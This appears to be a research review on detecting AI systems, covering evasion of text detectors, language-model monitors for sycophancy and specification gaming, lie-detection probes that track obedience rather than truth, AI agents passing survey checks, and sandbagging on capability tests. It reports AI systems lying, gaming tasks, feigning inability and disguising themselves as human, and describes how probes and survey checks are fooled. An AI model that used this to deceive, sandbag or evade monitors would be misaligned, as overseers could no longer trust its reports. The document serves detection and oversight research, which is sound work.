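Tests on a fixed collection of texts understate how often a person can evade a detector by adapting to it. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of rewritten texts and an opponent can check ten versions before submitting one. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be about 40 percent. Versions of the same text are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, though still above the 5 percent miss rate from the fixed test. *ARB* (2026), in its review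 of earlier research, cites evidence that detectors perform worse against opponents who adapt.

Masrour and colleagues ran an adaptive test by training a rewriting model on texts that their own detector had missed. The detector still caught 93.2 percent of the model's output at the default threshold. This test is more informative than a fixed benchmark, but it was one attempt by people with a commercial interest in the detector's success, and an outsider could keep trying after the first failure. Developers can also adapt. Epoch AI notes that they may update a commercial detector without notice, so a published weakness may no longer exist. Jabarian and Imas therefore recommend routine public audits, like the stress tests that regulators impose on banks.

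## Language models and internal probes as monitors

Researchers can ask a language model for a verdict on a text and also train a probe on its internal states. If the probe classifies the text correctly but the model answers wrongly, the evidence was present in those states but did not shape the answer. With human judges, researchers can only infer from the verdicts which cues the judges used.

### Asking a language model who wrote a text

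Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested language models on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote others on the same topics, many imitating a particular student's style.

In pilot work, four commercial models judged the chat messages under five versions of the instructions. No model labeled more than 16 percent of the AI messages as AI under any version. The two models that had written the messages recognized at most 7 and 14 percent of their own. People in a separate experiment ranked the messages well, with an AUC of 0.82.

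The models' confidence ratings suggest that these low hit rates had different causes. Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the instructions, so it could often rank the messages about as well as people did, but its threshold for labeling a message as AI was very strict. GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, which means it tended to rate the human messages as more machine-like than the AI ones.

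These results are compatible with the finding that the leading models of December 2026 match Pangram when asked who wrote a document. Those models are newer, and a chat message of a few short sentences contains much less evidence than a document.

### Evidence inside the model and in its answers

Laubrock used six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, to judge 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

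Each model had to answer "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). Laubrock subtracted the log probability of "Mensch" from that of "KI", which gives a graded score even when a model always answers the same way. In 23 of 36 combinations of model and text collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts.

The probes used the internal states at the end of the same prompt, where the model forms its answer. Laubrock trained them on some of the texts and tested them on others from different human originals. The table gives d' for the probes and for the models' own answers, before and after post-training.

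| | Chats | News | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

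The probes did well on every collection, while most of the models' answers were near or below chance. On the chats, four of the post-trained models had a G (the lens model's measure of how well a judge's weights match the best ones) between −0.49 and −0.61, so they used valid cues in reverse. They took long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection relied more on verbs and had a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages.

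The comparison favors the probes because only they were trained on labeled examples. Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, with a d' of 1.73 on the chats. The probe results therefore show that the evidence was available inside the models, but not that the models had a concept of machine authorship that they failed to express.

Laubrock also put labeled examples in the prompt. Sixteen examples reliably improved the answers in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, so at least part of the problem was a template that more information could correct. Even with the examples, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in all five cases where Laubrock compared them.

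### The effect of post-training

Post-training lowered d' in 14 of the 18 comparisons in the table, by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). When Laubrock repeated the test with two other wordings of the question, only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline every time. Post-training therefore tends to make these judgments worse, but not for every model and kind of text.

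Laubrock swapped internal states between versions of a model to find out where the change happens. A language model computes a state for every token at every layer, and each state can use earlier tokens but not later ones. If the question comes after the text, information about the text has to pass through the states that follow the text to reach the answer.

On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d' of 0.43, which fell to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example conversations. When Laubrock replaced the fine-tuned model's states for the text with the base model's, halfway through the network, d' stayed near zero (−0.11). Replacing the states for the tokens after the text instead raised it to 0.41, close to the base model's level. At this depth, the two versions differed in how they used the text to answer the question, and hardly at all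 in how they represented it.

The division is less clear in earlier layers, where the states for the text carried part of the difference in Apertus but none of it in OLMo 2. Laubrock traced authorship judgments in only these two models.

Post-training can also correct a model's answers. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on the Apertus base model separated true from false statements perfectly, but the model's answers were worse than chance (d' = −0.88), apparently because it answered as if the "not" were missing. After supervised fine-tuning, its answers were perfect too. The fine-tuning data for Apertus and OLMo 2 included thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but Laubrock found none to judge who had written a text.

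To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of German news articles. The model's d' rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chats. With random labels, d' was −0.06, 0.03 and −0.21, respectively.

The model had learned a set of cues for news from the correct labels, and some of those cues indicated the wrong label in chats. Simple word-counting classifiers trained on the news also ranked the chats backward, so the reversal comes from the texts themselves. A monitor that applies the same cues to every genre can therefore do well on one and worse than chance on another. The experiment did not reproduce the decline that OLMo 2's official fine-tuning had caused, so the reason for that decline is still uncertain.

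Telling a model how common AI texts are did not reliably correct its criterion. Raising the stated share from 20 to 80 percent changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, and should shift the log odds for every text by ln 16, or about 2.8. The base models shifted by only 6 to 51 percent of that amount. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, and the size of the overshoot depended on the wording.

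### Language models that watch for misbehavior

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,505 pairs of responses to test how well language-model monitors detect misbehavior by AI systems. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one contains misbehavior. The monitor sees the request and one response and decides whether the response is acceptable.

Safety and permission violations include harmful advice and insecure code. The researchers created the sycophancy cases by taking questions with known answers and adding a misleading hint, such as a user's claim to be certain that the answer is D. They kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it, which rules out most ordinary mistakes.

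In specification gaming, an AI system satisfies the literal wording of a task, or the check on it, without doing what the task was for, such as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Yang and colleagues provoked this behavior by adding pressures or loopholes to existing tasks, and two reviewers checked the results.

Across 22 monitors, miss rates ranged from under 10 percent to about 70 percent. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). The table gives the miss and false-alarm rates in percent for four of them, with the implied d' in parentheses.

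| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49 / 29 (0.6) | 29 / 25 (1.2) | 18 / 50 (0.9) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 / 47 (2.4) | 33 / 21 (1.2) | 10 / 65 (0.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 / 40 (1.8) | 24 / 18 (1.6) | 21 / 55 (0.7) |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 / 52 (1.0) | 49 / 14 (1.1) | 38 / 47 (0.4) |

All four monitors missed specification gaming less often than sycophancy, mainly because they flagged responses to the gaming tasks more readily. They flagged between 47 and 65 percent of the honest responses to those tasks, and each monitor's d' was lower for gaming than for sycophancy.

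Requiring monitors to quote evidence for a flag did not solve the problem. With this requirement, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 5 percent of the gaming but flagged 75 percent of the honest responses. Over all three kinds of misbehavior, its sensitivity (d') fell from about 1.4 to 1.3, so the requirement mostly lowered its threshold for flagging.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned small monitors on particular kinds of misbehavior. After training on insecure code, Qwen3-8B missed almost none of it, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose from 43 to 90 percent. They interpret such results as a failure to generalize, but the monitor's false-alarm rate on honest responses also fell, from 47 to 1 percent. Training had greatly raised the monitor's threshold for flagging a response, and it may even have made the monitor better at telling gamed responses from honest ones, since d' rose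 from about 0.25 to about 1.0. Ratings at several thresholds would be needed to settle this, because d' is uncertain when rates are so close to zero.

Some of the false alarms may also be justified, because the "benign" response to a harmful question is whichever of two responses human raters preferred, and it can still be harmful. The four monitors in the table were inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence of how the best monitors available in late 2026 would perform.

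### How a probe learns what a lie looks like

A lie and an honest mistake may look the same in a model's response, but the model's internal states may differ when it says something it represents as false.

To train a probe, researchers collect truthful and deceptive responses, run each one through the model, and record the internal state at a chosen layer and token. This state is a list of thousands of numbers, h. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b for which the score

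w · h + b

best separates the two groups. The weights are the probe's template, and they depend on every consistent difference between the groups, whether or not it has anything to do with lying.

Suppose a hypothetical model's internal states contain a feature for truth and a feature for following instructions, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, the honest responses also follow instructions and the dishonest ones break them. Honest responses average 2 higher on the truth feature and 3 higher on the instruction-following feature. The best weights for a linear probe are therefore (2, 3), which give a d' of √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 and an AUC of 0.99.

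The probe is now tested on lies that follow instructions and true answers that break them. The true answers still average 2 higher on truth, but they now average 3 lower on compliance. The probe's d' is (2 × 2 − 3 × 3)/3.6 = −1.4, and its AUC is 0.16. A probe that used only truth would have had an AUC of 0.92 on both the training data and this test. Because that is lower than the first probe's AUC on the training data, a developer choosing by training score would have picked the wrong probe.

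### Separating truth from its companions

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for this weakness. They collected 8,916 responses by having three open models each answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once while playing a character who rejects established facts. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Federation from *Star Trek*.

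Most of the probes separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the instructions to play a character appeared only with the false answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character's instructions, several probes scored below chance.

Further tests separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, a quiz awards points for wrong answers, and after many rounds the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer than to the right one. The persona-belief test assigns the model a character, such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and tells the model that its reply may agree or disagree with her.

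In the compliance test, the model must add 7 and 6 and give only a number in square brackets. The researchers insert two answers: (13), which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and [11], which is wrong but follows it. Other items require parentheses instead, so bracket shape doesn't reveal which answer is true. A probe that tracks truth should rate (13) as more honest than [11], while one that tracks obedience will do the reverse.

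The table shows what some of the probes were trained on and each one's AUC for rating true answers as more honest than false ones, using Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training examples | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts stated after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
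| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers about cities, then "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Improved probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests on this model. The compliance test was the most damaging. The probe in the fifth row, which was trained on the most examples, selected the wrong but obedient answer 97 percent of the time. Because post-training teaches assistants to be honest, a lie usually also violates instructions, and the probes had evidently learned to detect the violation.

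Even a probe that passes all three tests can fail. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on each test but only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character's instructions. Something the tests do not cover must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

### Whether role-play is lying

A common definition of lying is stating something one believes to be false. An actor who says on stage that the Earth is flat is not lying, so a probe that does not flag the line may be working correctly. This objection could also explain some of the scores below chance, since a flat-earther who says the Earth is round would be insincere.

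Von Klinski and colleagues reply by defining a lie relative to what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to deceive. They argue that a falsehood exposes the user to the same misinformation whatever the model's reason for producing it. That is a good reason to want to catch such statements, but it does not show that a probe meant to detect an intention to deceive should catch them.

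The objection does not apply to the compliance test, however, because nobody in it is playing a character and 11 is the wrong sum. The researchers did insert both answers, so one could object that the model chose neither, but inserting text does not by itself confuse the probes. When both answers to the persona questions followed ordinary assistant instructions, the AUC of the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.33 to 0.99.

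### Instructed and unprompted lies

Many of the lies in the training data come from models that researchers told to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a detector gave a deceptive response a higher lie score than a truthful response in the same scenario. The figure was between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed deception, depending on the model and the detector's training data, but between 0.53 and 0.72 for deception that nobody had requested. The sample of unprompted lies was small, and the researchers describe the missed ones as subtle, so the lower figures may be due as much to weak evidence as to differences between these lies and those in the training data.

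In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found a much smaller gap in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive, and others only gave it a reason to. The table shows the AUC of probes trained on one kind of deception and tested on either.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on unprompted lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.92 |
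| Unprompted lies | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The 0.92 may overstate the performance of the probe trained on instructed lies, because it comes from the best of several token selections. Such probes also did poorly at identifying the type of an unprompted lie. They correctly labeled 16 percent of fabrications and 39 percent of omissions, compared with 93 and 77 percent for probes trained on unprompted lies. The average difference between honest and deceptive states pointed in partly similar directions for instructed and unprompted lies, with a cosine of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions.

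Probes trained on unprompted lies may generalize better because these lies are harder to detect, which forces the probe to learn subtler cues. Alternatively, Luikham suggests that occasional mistakes by the language model that labeled these lies may have kept the probe from relying too heavily on details of the scenarios. The results come from one model and scenarios that another AI system wrote.

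Lies told under instruction also differ from lies told because deception is useful. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an instruction to deceive raised the share of cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash lied from 9 to 88 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53 percent of cases when deception was merely useful and in 86 percent when instructed. Instructed lies also used a wider range of methods, including invented policies, omissions and coercion. The instructed prompts contained worked examples of deception, which may have suggested some of these methods. If so, a probe trained on the results would learn partly from the researchers' idea of a lie.

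### Results by type of lie

Liars' Bench is a collection by Kretschmar and colleagues of lies with different motives and subjects. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on other deceptive responses and tested them on four sets from Liars' Bench. The table gives the AUC of a standard linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1, at an early and a later layer. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same set and tested on the other half.

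| Type of lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to convince the user of a falsehood about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

In the bottom row, the standard probe usually rated the false denials as more honest than the truthful responses. Moustafa and colleagues note that Liars' Bench had already reported an AUC of 0.12 for a similar probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The high score in the last column shows that the internal states did differ between the two kinds of response, so the standard probe was picking up a real difference but scoring it in the wrong direction.

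Part of the reason may be that a false denial of knowledge complies with post-training, which discourages assistants from helping with dangerous tasks. The internal feature that represents most lies as misconduct would then represent this one as good conduct, though Moustafa and colleagues did not test this explanation. Probes trained on a single set can also exploit incidental differences within it, so the last column may overstate how much of the evidence concerns lying.

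More complex probes did not help. One that could use combinations of features had AUCs of 0.16 and 0.12 on the false denials, about the same as the standard probe. This is consistent with the difficulty being in the examples rather than in how the probe weighs them.

### Artificial test cases

A more general objection is that none of these cases closely resembles an AI system that deceives people in pursuit of its own goals. The personas come from one-line instructions, and the formatting test concerns a simple sum. Yang and colleagues concede that they favored cases they could verify over natural ones because in a real failure it is often impossible to tell gaming from incompetence.

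The objection is stronger against good results than against bad ones. A probe that detects contrived lies may still miss natural ones, as the gap between instructed and unprompted deception suggests. But a probe that scores [11] above (13) has not learned to recognize falsehood in general, however artificial the question. Its developers could argue that this doesn't matter as long as lies and disobedience go together in practice, but an AI system could follow its formatting rules and finish its reports on time while lying about what is in them.

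Other gaps would remain even with better labels. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, though they note that models often drift into a harmful persona over a long conversation.

### Changing the training examples

Von Klinski and colleagues built their improved probe by adding examples in which truth and obedience conflict. They order the model to answer "No" to every question, then ask something like whether oxygen has the symbol O. They insert both answers and label each by whether it is true, so "Yes" counts as honest even though it disobeys the order and is very improbable after it.

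Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, because the new examples were meant to break those links. The persona questions are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. When both answers had the same instructions, the AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding probe without the new examples. A version limited to the older probe's topics did just as well, so the gain came from examples in which truth and obedience conflict, not from a wider range of facts.

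Moving the original probe from the last word of the statement to the marker that ends the assistant's turn had already made a larger difference on these questions, raising its AUC from 0.61 to 0.90. On the compliance test, however, this move only raised the AUC from 0.07 to 0.16, and the new examples accounted for the rest of the improvement. The improved probe still has weak spots. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUC was 0.69 for a character from the Harry Potter books, perhaps because so much of the model's training text presents that world's facts as true.

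Training probes on a wider range of examples may also help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a probe trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. On models trained to pursue a hidden goal, its median AUC for detecting lies that served the goal was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the older "Did you lie?" probe. The new probe also used six layers and many tokens, while the older one used a single layer and token, so the broader training data may explain only part of the improvement.

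Moustafa and colleagues' results suggest that training a probe on varied lies is not enough by itself. They trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of all three, and the mixture was never the best choice for any of the four sets. Each probe learned from only about a thousand of these examples. Adding types of lie also does not help a probe distinguish lying from disobedience if every type in the mixture involves disobedience.

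## Feigned inability in surveys and capability tests

Researchers who run online surveys want answers from people, so they have reason to suspect a respondent who performs too well. Evaluators who test AI systems for dangerous abilities may interpret failure as inability. The same deliberate error can therefore make a system look human in a survey and harmless in a capability test.

### Attention checks and reverse shibboleths

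Online surveys pay small sums, which attract people who click through without reading and people who run simple scripts that answer at random. An attention check is a question that any careful reader should get right, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. Trap questions ask about things that almost certainly never happened to the respondent, such as a trip to the moon. Both follow the rule that careful, coherent answers are good data, which guided online research for two decades, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. The rule works only if cheats are careless or incompetent, but modern AI systems answer carefully and competently.

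Some researchers therefore added tasks that are too hard for people, such as writing a program in the old language Fortran. Such a task is called a reverse shibboleth, because being able to do it reveals that the respondent is a machine. In the Bible, the Gileadites identified their enemies by their inability to pronounce "shibboleth".

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI respondent built on OpenAI's o4-mini against both kinds of question. It took 20 attention checks 300 times each and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. It never fell for a trap question. Given six reverse shibboleths, it declined to attempt the task 97.7 percent of the time. It always declined to write Fortran or quote the Constitution exactly, and it declined a calculus problem least often, at 88.3 percent.

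Declining such a task is very weak evidence that the respondent is a person, although completing it is evidence of a machine. If 99 percent of people decline (an invented figure) and the AI respondent declines 97.7 percent of the time, a refusal lowers the odds of a machine by only about 1 percent. Attention checks could even be misleading, because a failure suggests a person if 5 percent of honest people fail through carelessness and only 0.2 percent of AI respondents fail.

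The AI respondent feigned ignorance when asked for the capitals of US states, but it was still right 74.8 percent of the time, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person and a possible giveaway. Its accuracy ranged from 30.0 percent when posing as someone who had not finished high school to 95.5 percent when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree. To judge whether such scores are believable, a survey researcher would need to know how many capitals real people at each level of education can name.

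### Tests with a human baseline

Westwood's results show how one AI respondent performed, but not how people would have performed on the same questions. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison from 211 people who took a survey with 12 detection tests in person. More than 16 percent of them failed some of the tests, so a researcher using those tests online would have mistaken many honest respondents for machines.

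Five tests each flagged fewer than 2 percent of the people and more than 40 percent of the commercial AI agents (systems that can operate a web browser by themselves) when the agents had simple instructions. That implies a d' of at least 1.8 for each. One of the five was a reverse shibboleth in several parts, even though the agents were instructed not to show superhuman ability. The test that caught the most agents measured typing patterns. All five measure differences in how a machine does the task, and Zhang and colleagues point out that none of them depends on AI being less able than people.

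When failing any one of the five tests was enough to make a respondent suspect, the tests flagged 2.4 percent of the people and all of the agents given simple instructions. Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests caught every run by the six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey. A seventh designer, who knew the tests fully and could practice on them, built an agent that was never caught, although it did not attempt one of the five. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Keeping the tests secret therefore protects researchers, and so does the cost of cheating.

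The cost of running AI agents may not protect surveys for long. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each and compared them with 3,242 people. Three of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer, where each survey cost only electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine.

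Written answers distinguished the agents from people better than timing or ratings did. Rilla and colleagues measured this by the distance between the average person and the average run of each agent. That distance tends to grow with the number of features used to calculate it, and their representation of a text has hundreds, so the comparison probably favored written answers. It also does not show what share of individual respondents a researcher could classify correctly.

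### How common AI respondents are

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat by treating three situations as one. In the first, a person uses a language model to help with some answers. In the second, a person gives an agent a link and the agent completes the survey. In the third, agents maintain accounts on a survey platform and take surveys repeatedly without human help. They say that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that platforms such as Prolific check identities and devices and can compare a respondent's behavior across many surveys. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so others cannot check the results, though publishing it would also help cheats.

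The reply discloses that one of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026. The distinction between completing one survey and staying on a platform undetected is still sound, but the argument that platforms can catch persistent agents needs evidence from the platforms.

Some of that evidence comes from Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study in which the company's detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers and about 16 percent of 400 from a 13th, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI systems and 124 completed by people. But the 125 AI surveys came from only five systems, one of them made by Prolific, so they are little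 evidence of how well the detector works on agents the company had never seen. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine the detector.

The flagged responses in that study were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while AI chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, concluded that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts.

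In an independent study, Zhang and colleagues' five tests flagged 6.0 percent of respondents on Prolific and 41.0 percent of those on Mechanical Turk. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of humans, about 4 percent of the Prolific respondents and 40 percent of the Mechanical Turk respondents were agents. The true share on Prolific could be zero, because the failure rate there did not differ significantly from that of people tested in person. Both estimates may be too high, because people at home can look up answers or paste text, or too low, if the tests missed some agents. The figures support Rothschild and colleagues about Prolific but not about online surveys in general.

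### What older screening methods remove

The Pew Research Center used data from 11,114 US adults to compare three ways of removing bogus respondents, meaning those who make no effort to answer truthfully (Mercer 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). Pew published the results in August 2026 but collected the data in November 2024, about a year before Westwood's paper.

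On one trap question, 10 percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station. The second method was a commercial prescreening service, which checked technical data and the quality of answers to a few questions. The third kept only respondents whose name and address matched a list of registered voters. Nobody knew which respondents were bogus, so Mercer looked at three symptoms of careless answering: saying "yes" to nearly everything, giving irrelevant or meaningless written answers, and favoring whichever option came first.

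| Screening method | Respondents removed | "Yes" to 10 or more of 15 questions | Problematic written answers | Average advantage of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 points |
| Voter list | 64% | 12% | about 12% | 9 points |

Matching respondents to the voter list made two of the three symptoms worse. About half of the respondents declined to give contact details, and these were mostly honest people who cared about their privacy. Some bogus respondents supplied details that matched a real voter.

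The other two methods improved the data, but all three symptoms are signs of careless answering. An AI respondent like Westwood's, which never claimed an impossible experience, would pass the trap questions and make the remaining data look better by these measures. Only 1 percent of the written answers seemed to come from AI, but Mercer notes that these had an easily recognized style and that subtler ones may have gone unnoticed. So while the survey is good evidence about the bogus respondents of 2024, it is weak evidence about capable agents.

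### Scoring below chance

Developers and governments use capability tests to decide what safeguards an AI system needs. A low score shows that the system lacks an ability only if the system tried. Forensic psychologists face a similar problem with malingerers, people who feign an illness or injury for gain, and they treat some failures as evidence of knowledge.

In a symptom validity test, the examinee has to choose between a right and a wrong answer to each question, guessing if necessary. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes its use with defendants who claim to have forgotten a crime. The examiner asks about details from police reports or witnesses and offers the true answer and a plausible wrong one. A defendant who remembers nothing will be right about half the time. One who remembers and avoids the right answers will be right less often, which nobody can do reliably without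 knowing the right answers.

With 100 questions, the probability that a guesser gets k right is C(100, k)/2¹⁰⁰, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 100. The average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. Adding up the probabilities from 0 to 35 gives

P(35 or fewer right) ≈ 0.0018.

Only about two in a thousand guessers would score 35 or lower, so a score of 35 is strong evidence that the examinee knew many of the answers. A score near 50 is equally consistent with an examinee who knows nothing and one who knows everything but deliberately gets half the questions wrong. Mild avoidance of correct answers is also hard to detect, because someone who averages 40 percent correct will score 35 or lower in only about 18 percent of tests.

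Many malingerers get about half the answers right on forced choice tests. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies these tests catch 40 to 60 percent of people told to feign a deficit and clear about 95 percent of honest performers. Around 40 percent of the feigners say they chose wrong answers, while 45 to 50 percent say they mixed right and wrong answers to look like they were guessing.

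Mixing right and wrong answers by hand can leave a different trace, because people who try to be random switch too often. With two options, they switch about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Orthey and colleagues had 37 students feign red-green color blindness by mixing their answers over 100 trials, and compared them with simulated guessers. Counting right answers did not separate the two groups (AUC 0.53), but counting switches between right and wrong answers separated them moderately well (0.69). If every student had switched 60 percent of the time, the AUC would have been about 0.92, so many of them must have imitated chance better than that.

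Another 36 students saw squares whose colors varied from vivid to faint. Vividness makes no difference to a person who cannot tell red from green, but some feigners were right more often on the vivid squares and others less often. A test for a relationship between vividness and accuracy, in either direction, had an AUC of 0.70. In both experiments, the feigners removed the cue that the standard test uses but left another that it does not measure.

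Some tests set the threshold for suspecting feigned inability far above chance. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which examinees see 50 drawings and then pick each one out of a pair. Guessing would give a score of about 25, but examiners suspect malingering at 45 or lower, because the task looks hard but is easy even for people with real memory problems. Setting such a threshold requires knowing how people with real impairments perform. Evaluators of a new AI system have no equivalent group of otherwise identical systems that lack the ability being tested.

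### Small models told to underperform

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, applied the logic of symptom validity to three small language models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then after being told to underperform. Two further conditions brought the total to 24,000 trials. The questions had ten options labeled A to J, so guessing would be correct 10 percent of the time.

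After the instruction to underperform, accuracy was not significantly below chance for any of the 12 combinations of model and subject. The lowest was 15.6 percent, for Llama on law. The instruction had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave the same answer as before to between 61 and 89 percent of the questions. Llama responded by choosing the letters E and F much more often, rather than by avoiding right answers.

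The options had stayed in a fixed order, so the preference for E and F might have come from the way the questions were written. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) tested this with the same models and 2,000 questions, again in 24,000 trials. Each question appeared in its original order and with the options rotated, so that every option's text moved to a different letter. The table shows Llama's answers in the original order. Entropy measures how evenly the model used the ten letters:

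entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₀ ln p₁₀) / ln 10,

where p₁ is the share of answers that were A, and so on. It is 1 if the model uses all letters equally and 0 if it always gives the same one.

| Llama-3-8B | Chose E | Chose F | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, answering normally | 10.7% | 10.0% | 0.977 | 40.2% |
| First study, told to underperform | 31.8% | 26.1% | 0.793 | 26.0% |
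| Second study, told to underperform | 51.2% | 17.2% | 0.681 | 21.7% |

Rotating the options hardly changed these preferences. Llama still chose E 49.9 percent of the time and F 17.5 percent, so it was responding to the letter or its position more than to the content. Its accuracy was 72.1 percent when the right answer was at E and 4.3 percent when it was at A, compared with its normal 38.0 percent in that study.

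These figures also contradict the idea that the model was avoiding right answers. If it had chosen by letter alone, it would have picked E about half the time whether or not E was right. It picked E 72.1 percent of the time when E was right, so knowing the right answer still made it more likely to choose it. A symptom validity test checks for the opposite effect, where knowing the right answer makes a test-taker less likely to choose it.

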